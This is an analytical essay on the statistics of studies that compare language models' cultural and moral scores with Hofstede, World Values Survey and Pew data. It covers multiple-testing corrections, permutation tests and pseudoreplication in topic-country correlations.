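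When mBERT is scored with both answer words, its masculinity scores have a correlation of 0.37 with Hofstede's country scores. In one of the rescored versions the correlation is 0.73, with a p-value of about 0.005. On its own this would be a strong result, and a paper on masculinity in language models might have led with it. Bonferroni and Holm both compare the p-value with 0.05/18, or 0.0028, and the result fails. Benjamini-Hochberg starts with the same threshold but relaxes it when other p-values are small too. The result would have passed if one other p-value had been below 0.0056, or two others below 0.0083. The other correlations in the table are too weak for that, so it fails all three corrections.

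For Hofstede's dimensions within each country, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/39, or 0.0013, but the smallest possible p-value with six dimensions is 0.0028. Even a model that ordered the dimensions perfectly in every country would therefore have failed. Holm's rule starts at the same threshold, so no result could pass it either. Under Benjamini-Hochberg a result could pass, but only if at least three of the 39 orders were perfect, and the table has nothing close to that. The lack of significant results after Bonferroni or Holm correction is no evidence about the models, because no data could have produced one.

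The approximation hides this limit. It gives the correlation of 0.99 a p-value of about 0.0003, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0013. Someone who ran the standard software and then applied Bonferroni would report the correlation as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.0056, nearly 20 times the approximate one.

Only one of the 15 correlations remains significant after a Bonferroni correction within its own table. It is the correlation of −0.86 between XLM-R's scores and the survey's for the 11 World Values Survey categories in Turkey, where the model's ranking was almost the reverse of the survey's. Crafton Hills College's *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank-Order Correlation Coefficient* (2017) gives 0.873 as the cut-off for a two-sided p-value of 0.001 with 11 units, so the result just misses that level. Counting the possible rank orders gives a p-value of about 0.0012,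 just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00128. Because the result passes Bonferroni, it also passes the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections.

This result passes only narrowly, and it would fail if the family included even one of the other tables. With all 180 tests in one family, none of the 15 significant results passes any of the three corrections. Whether or not it passes, a strong negative correlation is poor support for the idea that the models reflect the surveys. There is also no obvious reason why XLM-R would have learned Turkish values backwards. More likely explanations are chance and some feature of how the researchers scored the categories, because within-country rankings depend heavily on the scoring.

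### Why a ranking within one country depends on the formulas

Researchers can choose the constant in each of Hofstede's formulas, and they usually pick one that puts the scores between 0 and 100. That range is a convention, and the *Dimension data matrix* page lists scores that its maintainers changed to fit it. In 2014, for instance, they lowered Greece's uncertainty avoidance score from 112 to 100 and Malaysia's power distance score from 104 to 100.

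A constant shifts every country's score equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between countries. But it can greatly change a comparison between dimensions within one country, because each dimension has its own constant. In the following invented example, the two sets of model scores differ only in the constant for individualism, which is 40 higher in the last column.

| Dimension | Survey score | Model score | Model score with a higher constant |
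|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 70 | 12 | 12 |
| Individualism | 30 | −20 | 20 |
| Masculinity | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 85 | 18 | 18 |
| Long-term orientation | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Indulgence | 40 | −8 | −8 |
| **Rho** | | **0.83** | **0.14** |

The correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.14, although the model's answers are the same in both columns. A researcher could also choose constants that raise it to 1.

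Gerlach and Eriksson point out that the published country scores come from the original questionnaire and not from any of its revisions, whereas Arora and colleagues used the formulas of the 2013 version. The questions and their weights differ, so no single set of constants fits both the survey and the model. Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* page rules out this kind of comparison even when the respondents are people. It warns against using the questionnaire in one country without a matched sample from another, and describes it as unusable for studying a single group.

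The World Values Survey categories have a similar weakness, although they have no such constants. A category's average depends on which questions the survey's designers put in it and how strongly they worded them. If most people everywhere agree with the statements about happiness and reject those about bribery, the two categories will have the same order in nearly every country. A model that had learned this general pattern, and nothing about any particular culture, would get a positive correlation for all 13 countries. If the researchers had disturbed the pattern by rewording the questions, the correlations could be negative for many countries at once.

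This makes the within-country correlations tend strongly to rise and fall together. Changing one constant shifts a model's scores for all 13 countries, and the three models share that shift because they are scored with the same formulas. The 39 correlations may therefore contain little more information than a handful would.

### When tests share countries

Tests that compare countries also depend on one another because all the correlations, in both the main results and the rescored versions, use the same 13 countries. If Vietnam happens to have unusual scores in two categories, both in the survey and in the model, it will shift both correlations.

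The strength of this effect has a simple approximate formula. Suppose one test correlates model scores x₁ with survey scores y₁, and another correlates x₂ with y₂ for the same countries. If the model scores have no real association with the survey scores, the correlation between the two results, over many imagined repetitions of the study, is about

corr(x₁, x₂) × corr(y₁, y₂).

When both factors are near zero, the tests are nearly independent. When two models are compared with the same survey scores, the second factor is 1, and only the agreement between the models matters. Two of the study's models agree at 0.81 on political interest, so their correlations with the survey share most of their chance variation. If one of these correlations is a false positive, the other has a more than 40% chance of being one too, compared with 5% for an independent test.

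The Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests depend on one another, but it becomes stricter than necessary. If three models had identical scores, the right threshold for the World Values Survey tests would be 0.05/11 instead of 0.05/33, and the smallest significant correlation would drop from about 0.80 to about 0.74. Real models' scores are somewhere between identical and unrelated, so the right threshold for them is hard to find.

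### Shuffling the countries once for all tests

Westfall and Young solved this problem in 1993 with a permutation test that covers a whole family at once. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, an introduction to the subject, describes it under the name maxT. For one table of correlations between countries, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Calculate every correlation between a model and the survey, ignoring the signs.
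2. Shuffle the country labels on the survey scores once. A country's survey scores move together, so Germany's scores for all 11 categories might go to Vietnam. The model scores stay where they are.
3. Recompute every correlation with the shuffled labels and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. Find the value that only 5% of the largest correlations exceed, and declare significant any observed correlation above it.
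5. Remove the significant results from the family and find a new threshold for those that remain. Stop when there are no new significant results.

The method works because step 2 applies a single shuffle to all the tests. This breaks the link between model and survey, which is the association under test, but preserves the relationships among survey categories and the similarities among models. Shuffling the countries separately for each test would destroy these relationships, and the largest correlation would then usually be too large. With one shuffle for all tests, three identical models produce each correlation three times, and the repetitions do not raise the maximum. The threshold therefore accounts for the dependence among the tests without anyone having to estimate it.

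If there are no real associations, the observed data are equivalent to one more shuffle, so their largest correlation has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This is the family-wise error rate, the chance of getting at least one false positive. The calculation assumes that all countries are interchangeable, which is not quite true of neighbours with closely related languages.

Hemerik gives an even smaller example, which tests whether fuel economy in five car models correlates with each of ten other features, such as engine size and horsepower, at a level of 0.1. Five cars have only 120 possible orders, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 1/60. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by ten, giving 1/6, which is above 0.1, so no result can be significant. The Westfall-Young threshold is a correlation of 0.931, and two features exceed it, with correlations of 0.953 and 0.941. Removing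 them lowers the threshold only to 0.929, and no further feature passes. Westfall-Young works here because the features are closely related. A shuffle that produces a high correlation with engine size tends to produce one with horsepower too, so high correlations are concentrated in relatively few of the 120 shuffles. In a much larger example, with 4,088 tests, Holm's rule gave 53 significant results and the Westfall-Young procedure gave 74.

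There is also a theoretical reason to prefer it. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, when tests depend on one another within blocks and few of the associations are real, no other single-threshold method that controls the family-wise error rate can have more power as the number of tests grows. A table of 33 tests is far from that limit, so the proof does not settle how much power the procedure would gain here. The gain would come from similarities among the models and among the survey categories.

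The procedure requires each country's scores, so nobody can apply it to the printed correlations alone, but with the scores it would take seconds on an ordinary computer. Probably few of the 15 results would remain significant. Even if the three models were identical, the threshold for a table of World Values Survey categories would be about 0.74, and most correlations between countries in the appendix are well below that.

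Shuffling countries would help more with the within-country tests. The researchers could average a model's 13 within-country correlations, then shuffle the country labels so that each country's model scores are compared with another country's survey scores, and see whether the average falls. A model that had learned only what people everywhere tend to endorse would do equally well with the wrong country. The constants in Hofstede's formulas would affect the matched and mismatched averages alike, so they could no longer create a false positive. The limit of 720 orders would no longer apply, because 13 countries can be ordered in more than six billion ways. Each model would need one test per survey instead of 13.

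### Sixteen significant results between the models

By contrast, 16 of the 51 correlations between pairs of models are significant, where 2.6 would be expected by chance. All 16 are positive, and all pass an exact test, unlike the results in the appendix.

| Comparison | Tests | Significant | Expected by chance | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and surveys, main results | 51 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
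| Models and surveys, appendix | 180 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Models with one another | 51 | 16 | 2.6 | 0 |

If the tests were independent, the probability of 16 or more significant results would be about two in a billion. They are not independent, because each model appears in two of the three pairs, but this dependence cannot explain the surplus. Even if the three pairs always gave identical results, so that there were only 17 tests, the probability would be about one in 8,000. Among the 33 comparisons for World Values Survey categories, about three remain significant after a Bonferroni correction and five after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The Bonferroni count is approximate because one correlation is close to the threshold.

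So something about the 13 languages raises or lowers different models' scores in the same way, which means the scores are not pure noise. On political interest, the three models' scores agree closely, yet none of their correlations with the survey exceeds 0.25. Random variation in the scores is therefore unlikely to explain the weak match with the survey in this category, though with only 13 countries, the true correlation could still be moderate.

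Shared knowledge of values is one possible cause of the agreement, and the shared translations are another. An awkward sentence in Bengali would shift the scores for Bengali in the same direction in each model. Such shifts would produce the observed pattern of many positive correlations between models and none with the surveys. Similar training text could do the same, since two of the models learned from Wikipedia in largely the same languages.

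Researchers could separate these explanations by giving each model a different translation of the same questions. This would remove most of the agreement caused by the wording but leave the agreement caused by the training text. The published comparisons used one translation per language, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Pairs of countries

The study also compared 78 pairs of countries in each of three models, which makes 234 tests per survey. At the 5% level, we would expect about 11.7 significant differences by chance. On Hofstede's dimensions, the three models had eight, zero and five, for a total of 13. On the World Values Survey questions, they had 33, 40 and 36, for a total of 109.

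The second total is far more than chance would produce, but it does not show that the models distinguish 109 pairs of cultures. A few languages with unusual scores could produce all of these results, even if the models scored the other nine or ten countries alike. Each of the 13 countries is in 12 of the 78 pairs, so if the scores for one language were unusual, for whatever reason, all 12 of its pairs could be significant. Three unusual languages would affect 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 pairs, the number that were significant for one of the models, and four would affect 42, more than any model reached.

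Arora and colleagues do not name the test they used for the pairs. If it treated the more than 200 survey questions as independent, it would also have exaggerated the evidence for each pair, because questions on the same subject tend to get similar scores and an answer word that appears in many questions shifts all their scores together.

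## A thousand topic-country pairs treated as independent

Arora and colleagues had only 13 countries for each correlation, so they could detect little. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, counted each combination of a moral topic and a country as one unit, which gave them 1,028 units. If these units were independent, a correlation of 0.06 would be significant. But they come from only 19 topics, and on some topics, such as violence against other people, most countries give similar answers.

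### The score and the correlations

The ethical section of the World Values Survey asks how justifiable certain actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ramezani and Xu averaged the answers for each topic in each of 55 countries and rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. The 19 topics and 55 countries give 1,028 topic-country pairs, since 17 of the possible 1,045 are missing. They also used a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, in which about 100 people per country judged eight topics morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. It supplied 312 pairs.

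The models, now long superseded, had learned mostly from English text. For divorce in France, the prompt was "In France getting a divorce is", followed by one of two opposed judgments. There were five such pairs of judgments: always or never justifiable, morally good or bad, right or wrong, ethically right or wrong, and ethical or unethical. The probe score is the average over the five pairs of

log P(last token of the positive judgment) − log P(last token of the negative judgment),

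where a token is a word or a piece of one. For GPT-3, the researchers also tried a multiple-choice question with three answers, which they asked five times and averaged. As a baseline, they left the country out of the prompt, so that each topic had a single score for the whole world.

| Model and method | World Values Survey, country named | No country | Pew, country named | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
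| GPT-2 Large, word probabilities | 0.207 | 0.226 | 0.468 | 0.157 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.352 | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3, word probabilities | 0.411 | 0.346 | 0.503 | 0.340 |

These are Pearson correlations. On the World Values Survey, all three correlations computed with the country named have p-values below 0.001. Ramezani and Xu concluded that the models have some knowledge of different countries' moral norms.

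### How much information the pairs carry

Suppose GPT-2 Large gives a low score to stealing property in France. It will probably give a low score in Chile and Japan too, because the prompts differ by one word. The survey scores for stealing are also low nearly everywhere. The model and the survey then agree in 55 countries, but this is essentially one agreement, which could be a coincidence. Counting repeated measurements as independent units is called pseudoreplication.

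The size of the problem depends on how similar the scores within a topic are. The intraclass correlation measures this: it is the correlation between the scores of two countries on the same topic, or equivalently the share of the variance that lies between topics. Let ρx be its value for the model's scores, ρy its value for the survey's, and m the number of countries per topic. The variance of the estimated correlation is then larger than the usual formula assumes by a factor of about

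1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy.

The formula can be derived by scaling both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the correlation the average of the products x × y. If the model and the survey are unrelated, two products from the same topic have a correlation of ρx × ρy, and two from different topics have a correlation of zero. Each product is therefore correlated with the m − 1 others from its topic, and each of these correlations adds ρx × ρy to the variance.

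Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same expression for regression, where ρy refers to the errors. When there is no association, the errors are the survey scores, so the expression also applies to a test of zero correlation. Even a weak correlation within groups matters if the groups are large. In one example, an analysis of earnings for 18,946 people in 49 American states, errors within a state correlated at only 0.032, but the correct standard error for a state-level variable was 3.7 times the usual one.

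Neither intraclass correlation is in the paper, so this calculation is an illustration. If both are 0.7 and there are 55 countries per topic, the factor is 1 + 54 × 0.49, or about 27.5. Dividing 1,028 by this gives an effective sample size of about 37, so a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be significant.

| Assumed value of both intraclass correlations | Effective sample size | Smallest significant correlation |
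|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,028 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.46 |

The last row is a check on the formula. If every country had the same score on each topic, the 19 topics could contain only 19 independent units, and the formula gives 19.

At 0.7, GPT-2 Large's correlation of 0.207 has a p-value of about 0.22, not below 0.001. The two GPT-3 results have p-values of about 0.03 and 0.01. On the Pew survey, with eight topics, the effective sample size is about 16 and the significance threshold is a correlation of about 0.50. GPT-2 Large's 0.468 is therefore not significant, GPT-3's 0.503 is barely significant, and its 0.657 is clearly significant.

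These p-values are probably still too low. Cameron and Miller warn that such corrections become unreliable when there are few groups, which can mean fewer than 20 or 50, depending on the data. The formula also doesn't account for similarities between topics within a country or between neighbouring countries.

### Knowing that theft is wrong and knowing where divorce is

A larger effective sample would still leave the question of what the correlation measures. A model can score well by knowing that people everywhere condemn theft more than divorce. That is knowledge about topics. Knowing in which countries people condemn divorce is knowledge about countries, and it was the subject of the study. An invented example separates the two:

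| Topic | Country | Survey score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Theft | B | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Theft | C | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Divorce | A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Divorce | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Divorce | C | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Over all six pairs the correlation is 0.92. Within each topic it is −1, because the model ranks the countries backwards.

The prompts without a country are a real example of this. GPT-2 Large's scores from these prompts are the same for France and Pakistan, yet they correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.226, slightly higher than its scores from prompts that named the country. On the same survey, naming the country raised the correlation for GPT-3's word probabilities from 0.346 to 0.411. On the Pew survey, it raised the correlation in all three cases, including from 0.157 to 0.468 for GPT-2 Large. These gains could reflect knowledge of countries, or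 they could come from the wording, since adding "In France" to a sentence can change which topics score high as well as which countries do.

A model can reach a high pooled correlation with little information about countries. If 70% of the variance in the survey lies between topics, a model that gave every country the exact world average for each topic would reach a correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84.

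The remedy is to correlate the scores across countries within each topic. Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, did this for 18 moral issues in 63 countries. They asked GPT-4 to estimate each country's average on the survey's scale. The correlation within an issue averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport to 0.90 for homosexuality.

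GPT-4 seemed to place countries on a single line from conservative to liberal and derive all its estimates from that, which would explain this range. For sexual and personal issues, including abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its country averages correlated with the survey's at 0.85. With 63 countries, that is strong evidence that GPT-4 could identify where people accept divorce and homosexuality. For violence and dishonesty, the correlation was only 0.23 (p = 0.07), because a country's liberalism has little to do with how its people judge bribery. A single correlation pooled across all issues would have hidden this difference.

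The two kinds of correlation can diverge on other surveys too. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. With the model Qwen 2.5-7B, the pooled correlation was 0.822 and the median within a question was 0.443. Wang reported the pooled figure only as a "counterexample", because much of it came from differences in scale length between questions. On 11 of the questions the model ranked the countries backwards, mostly where the numbers on the answer scale ran against the direction of the question. Stating in words what the two ends of the scale meant largely removed these reversals. Averaging the survey answers of nearby countries gave 0.55, higher than the model's median of 0.443.

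Testing each topic separately brings back the problem of multiple tests. Ramezani and Xu's data would give 19 correlations per model instead of one, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 62%. With 55 countries, a single correlation must reach about 0.27 to be significant, or about 0.39 after a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests. If the true correlation is 0.3, the correction lowers the chance of detecting it from about 61% to 22%.

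That is stricter than necessary because the topics are related. In the survey data, Strimling and colleagues found that two underlying factors accounted for 78% of the variation between countries across the 18 issues. The eight sexual and personal issues are nearly equivalent to a single question. Applying each shuffle of the country labels to all topics together, as in the Westfall-Young procedure, would account for this.

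### Twenty models on the same surveys

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, extended the method to 20 models, using the same two surveys. They computed log-probabilities for most models, but asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for a rating between −1 and 1 because OpenAI's chat models do not expose log-probabilities.

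Nineteen models have a result on the World Values Survey. Fifteen of the correlations are significant, 13 with p-values below 0.001, and seven of the 15 are negative.

Taken literally, the seven negative results would mean that these models rate as acceptable what people condemn. Among the 16 models with published weights, eight correlations are positive and eight negative, with an average of −0.02 and a typical size (root mean square) of 0.24. If the models' scores had no association with the survey and the pairs were independent, the typical size would be 0.03. With no association, about 19 independent units would produce a typical size of 0.24, and there are 19 topics. This check is rough, because real associations would also spread the correlations out and related models tend to have similar scores. But it suggests that the 0.7 in the illustration was not too pessimistic.

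With the illustrative threshold of 0.32, seven of the 15 results remain significant, five positive and two negative. Holm's correction for 19 models then leaves only GPT-3.5 (0.543), GPT-4o (0.504) and GPT-4o-mini (0.472).

### Why GPT-2 Large changed sign

Both studies tested GPT-2 Large, with conflicting results. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024), an earlier replication from the same group at Utrecht University, helps narrow down the reasons. Both groups also tried a second template, "People in France believe getting a divorce is".

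| Study | Template | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramezani and Xu | In [country] | 0.207 | 0.468 |
| Ramezani and Xu | People in [country] believe | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Papadopoulou and colleagues | In [country] | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Papadopoulou and colleagues | People in [country] believe | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Both | 0.007 | −0.256 |

The correlations depend partly on the template. Ramezani and Xu put the better-performing template in their main text and the other in an appendix, where GPT-3's correlation on the World Values Survey falls from 0.411 to 0.078. Mohammadi and colleagues used both templates, and a companion paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), describes averaging them. But the template cannot fully explain the differences in results, because Papadopoulou and colleagues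 got −0.23 on Pew with the same template and word pairs that had given 0.468.

The choice of words matters at least as much. When Papadopoulou and colleagues scored each word pair separately, GPT-2 Large's correlations on Pew ranged from −0.32 for "ethical or unethical" to 0.32 for "morally good or bad". On the World Values Survey they ranged from −0.48 to 0.04.

The studies also seem to have calculated the probabilities differently. Ramezani and Xu's formula uses only the probability of the last token. "Always justifiable" and "never justifiable" end in the same token, so the score leaves out how likely the model is to write *always* or *never*. Suppose *always* has a probability of 0.01, *never* 0.04, and *justifiable* 0.02 after either. The last-token score is log(0.02/0.02), or 0, while the score for the whole phrase is log(0.0002/0.0008), or −1.39. Mohammadi and colleagues describe comparing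 the log-probabilities of the complete statements, which would include this difference.

Missing answers are another discrepancy. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced them with 0 before averaging, on a scale that starts at 1. This lowers the averages, although the companion paper says it keeps missing answers from affecting them. If 10% of a country's respondents skip a question and the others average 6, the country's score drops to 5.4. If the question was not asked in a country, that country's average is 0, lower than if everyone had answered "never justifiable". Ramezani and Xu do not describe how they treated missing answers, though their 17 missing pairs suggest that they left such cases out. Replacing missing answers with 0 is unlikely to have reversed the sign by itself, because it affects the survey scores used for every model and several models still have high positive correlations.

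No single difference explains the reversal. None of the GPT-2 Large correlations in the table is significant by the illustrative thresholds, so there may have been no stable association to reproduce.

### A heatmap of a thousand correlations

Mohammadi and colleagues also correlated each model with each country separately and showed the results in a heatmap. With 19 models, this gives 1,045 correlations for the 55 countries in the World Values Survey and 741 for the 39 countries in Pew. If there were no real correlations, about 52 of the first set and 37 of the second would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The paper doesn't mention significance tests for these correlations or a correction for multiple comparisons.

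The units here are topics, so n is 19 for the World Values Survey and 8 for Pew. The correlation in a cell must reach about 0.46 for the World Values Survey and 0.71 for Pew to be significant by itself. A Bonferroni correction across all the cells in each heatmap would raise these thresholds to about 0.8 and 0.97.

The cells in a row also depend on one another. If both intraclass correlations are 0.7, the chance errors in two countries' correlations with the same model correlate at about 0.49. An entirely red row may therefore reflect one chance match on the order of the topics, repeated for every country. Mohammadi and colleagues read the Pew heatmap as showing strong support for the model Falcon-40I in parts of the Middle East. A correlation of 0.67 across eight topics has a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.93. A claim about a region would need a direct comparison between groups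 of countries, which the heatmap's colours do not provide.

### Stronger models and fine-tuning

The stronger models' positive correlations are less likely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also had correlations of 0.566, 0.618 and 0.678 on Pew, all above the illustrative threshold of 0.50. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), a follow-up with 20 models, used direct ratings given after step-by-step reasoning and averaged five replies. Its correlations on the World Values Survey ranged from 0.666 to 0.903, too high to arise by chance with 19 topics.

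That study applied a Holm correction across the 20 models. If the 1,045 pairs are counted as independent, correcting for 20 tests raises the threshold only from 0.06 to about 0.09. Allowing for the shared topics raises it to about 0.32, so the dependence between pairs matters far more here than the number of models.

The follow-up also shows how much the correlations depend on the probe. GPT-4o's rose from 0.504 to 0.890 between the two studies, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 0.036 to 0.661 even though both of its figures come from log-probabilities. Two of the five word pairs had changed, and missing answers now counted as the midpoint of the scale, which the researchers list as a limitation. Differences this large for the same model make rankings of models unreliable. Because the correlations pool topics and countries, most of each correlation could come from reproducing the topics' world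 averages.

The same question applies to Ramezani and Xu's fine-tuning experiment. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on survey answers, written as sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable", and tested it on pairs they had held back.

| Held back | World Values Survey, before | After | Pew, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.271 | 0.832 | 0.204 | 0.818 |
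| Whole countries | 0.225 | 0.759 | 0.055 | 0.764 |
| Whole topics | 0.286 | 0.508 | −0.146 | 0.733 |

The gains are large and all in the same direction. For the 11 held-out countries in the World Values Survey, the 202 test pairs have an effective sample size of about 35 under the same assumptions. This gives an interval of 0.57 to 0.87 around the correlation of 0.759, well above the original 0.225. The model clearly learned something that carries over to new countries. But it had seen all 19 topics during training, and knowing each topic's average in other countries would be enough to produce a correlation of this size.

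Holding back whole topics is a harder test, because the model can't average answers it has seen on those topics. It must generalise from other topics, perhaps by learning which countries are more permissive. The test used only four topics from the World Values Survey and two from Pew. With two topics, a random guess about which one people find more acceptable is right half the time, and a correct guess can raise the pooled correlation considerably. Correlations within each held-back topic would show whether the model had learned differences between countries, but Ramezani and Xu report only the pooled ones.

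## Nineteen topics or eight: whether models know which moral questions divide countries

People nearly everywhere condemn stealing, but opinions about sex before marriage differ widely between countries. In a second analysis, Ramezani and Xu tested whether models can identify which topics divide countries. This analysis counts each topic once, which avoids the inflated sample of 1,028 topic-country pairs but leaves only 19 topics for the World Values Survey and eight for the Pew survey.

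### Comparing spreads

For each topic, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the survey's country averages, which is small if countries agree and large if they disagree. They did the same with the model's scores for those countries, then correlated the two sets of standard deviations across topics. A high correlation means the model's scores vary most between countries on the topics where people's answers also vary most.

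A model gains nothing here by knowing that people judge theft more harshly than divorce. But the standard deviations also discard the direction of every difference. In this invented example, the model ranks three countries backwards on each topic:

| Topic | Survey scores (A, B, C) | Standard deviation | Model scores (A, B, C) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 | 0.1 |
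| Tax fraud | −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Divorce | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.4 |

The standard deviations still correlate at 0.996.

How much countries differ on a topic also depends on the topic's average rating. If most people in every country answer "never justifiable", the country averages all fall near the bottom of the scale. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) lists stealing, violence against other people and wife-beating as the World Values Survey topics with the least disagreement. A model that writes out ratings between −1 and 1 has the same floor as the survey, so it could get the spreads between countries roughly right just from how strongly the world condemns each topic. The log-probability scores of older models have no such floor.

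### Three significant results and their p-values

Ramezani and Xu had six sets of scores, counting GPT-3's word probabilities and its multiple-choice answers separately. Three correlations on the World Values Survey were significant: 0.734 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.618 for Sentence-BERT and 0.579 for the smallest GPT-2. Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and its score is the sentence's position on a line from wrong to right. GPT-3's results were not significant, although it had done better than GPT-2 Large in the pooled analysis. GPT-3's scores for stealing varied more between countries than its scores for abortion. On the Pew survey, none of the six correlations was significant.

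The paper gives p < 0.001 for all three significant results, but this is correct only for GPT-2 Medium. The p-value of a Pearson correlation follows from r and n alone. The standard test calculates

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 0.579 and 19 topics, t is 2.93 and the p-value is about 0.009. For 0.618 the p-value is about 0.005, and for 0.734 about 0.00035. With 19 topics, a correlation must reach about 0.69 to have a p-value below 0.001. A one-sided test would halve the p-values, which is not enough to explain the discrepancy.

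An appendix table repeats the 0.579 with three asterisks, the mark for p < 0.001. Some Pew results in the table have too few asterisks. With eight topics, a correlation of 0.944 has a p-value of about 0.0004 but is marked with two asterisks instead of three, and 0.839 has a p-value of about 0.009 but is marked with one instead of two. The asterisks on the Pew results would all be right for seven topics, so that calculation may have left out one topic.

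These Pew results come from the fine-tuning experiment with the smallest GPT-2. Fine-tuning raised the model's correlations between spreads to between 0.84 and 0.95 across the two surveys. The highest, 0.953, comes from the version trained without two of Pew's eight topics. A correlation over two topics can only be 1 or −1, so this figure must include topics from the training data. It is evidence that GPT-2 can learn the spreads from survey answers, but not that it can infer them for a new topic.

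### Where the corrections disagree

The six models and two surveys make a family of 12 tests. The table compares the recomputed p-values with the threshold each correction sets.

| Model | r | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.734 | 0.00035 | 0.0042: significant | 0.0042: significant | 0.0042: significant |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.618 | 0.0048 | 0.0042: no | 0.0045: no, stop | 0.0083: significant |
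| GPT-2 | 0.579 | 0.0094 | 0.0042: no | no | 0.0125: significant |

If all three p-values had been below 0.001, every result would have passed every correction, so the paper's error hides a disagreement between the methods.

If the risk of any false positive among the 12 tests must be at most 5%, only GPT-2 Medium's result passes. Sentence-BERT's narrowly fails Holm's rule, which a correlation of 0.621 would have passed. The two correlations differ by much less than chance variation between samples of 19 topics, so the tests don't show that only GPT-2 Medium's scores reflect which topics divide countries.

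A reader who can tolerate an occasional error may accept all three, although passing Benjamini-Hochberg does not mean that each has a 95% chance of being real. The longer list is more useful for choosing models for a larger study, because a false lead does little harm there. Holm's rule is the better standard for anyone claiming that a particular model has this knowledge.

Neither method corrects for the choice of prompt. Ramezani and Xu ran eight more tests with their second template, "People in [country] believe", and reported them in an appendix. None was significant. Including them brings the total to 20 tests, and Benjamini-Hochberg then keeps two results instead of three, dropping the correlation of 0.579. More importantly, switching to the second template lowers GPT-2 Medium's correlation on the World Values Survey from 0.734 to −0.357.

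### What eight topics can detect

With eight topics, the significance threshold of about 0.71 for a single correlation rises to about 0.88 with a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests.

| True correlation | Power with 8 topics | Power with 19 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 34% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 99% |

The lack of significant results on Pew therefore does not contradict the positive results on the World Values Survey. Even if the three models' true correlations on Pew equaled their measured correlations on the other survey, all three would miss significance about 20% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. Significant estimates also tend to be too high, so the true correlations are probably smaller and the chance of missing them greater. GPT-2 Medium's Pew correlation would have to be below about −0.07 to differ significantly from 0.734.

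The two surveys also cover different topics. The World Values Survey has many questions on violence and dishonesty, which most people condemn, alongside questions on sex and family, which divide countries. A model could get a high correlation by separating these two groups. Pew's eight topics are contraception, divorce, abortion, homosexuality, alcohol, extramarital affairs, gambling and sex between unmarried adults. Only affairs are condemned almost universally, so the same knowledge would help much less. A model could therefore have a high correlation on one survey and a low one on the other without the difference being due to chance.

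### The follow-ups from Utrecht

Meijer and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and small versions of OPT, Qwen and BLOOM. All of these models have long been superseded. OPT was trained mainly on English text, while Qwen and BLOOM are multilingual. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published correlations and the number of topics.

| Model | World Values Survey (19 topics) | 95% interval | Pew (8 topics) | 95% interval |
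|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.195 | −0.60 to 0.28 | −0.090 | −0.75 to 0.66 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.115 | −0.54 to 0.36 | 0.617 | −0.16 to 0.92 |
| OPT | −0.035 | −0.48 to 0.43 | −0.095 | −0.75 to 0.65 |
| Qwen | −0.200 | −0.60 to 0.28 | 0.102 | −0.65 to 0.75 |
| BLOOM | −0.118 | −0.54 to 0.36 | 0.608 | −0.17 to 0.92 |

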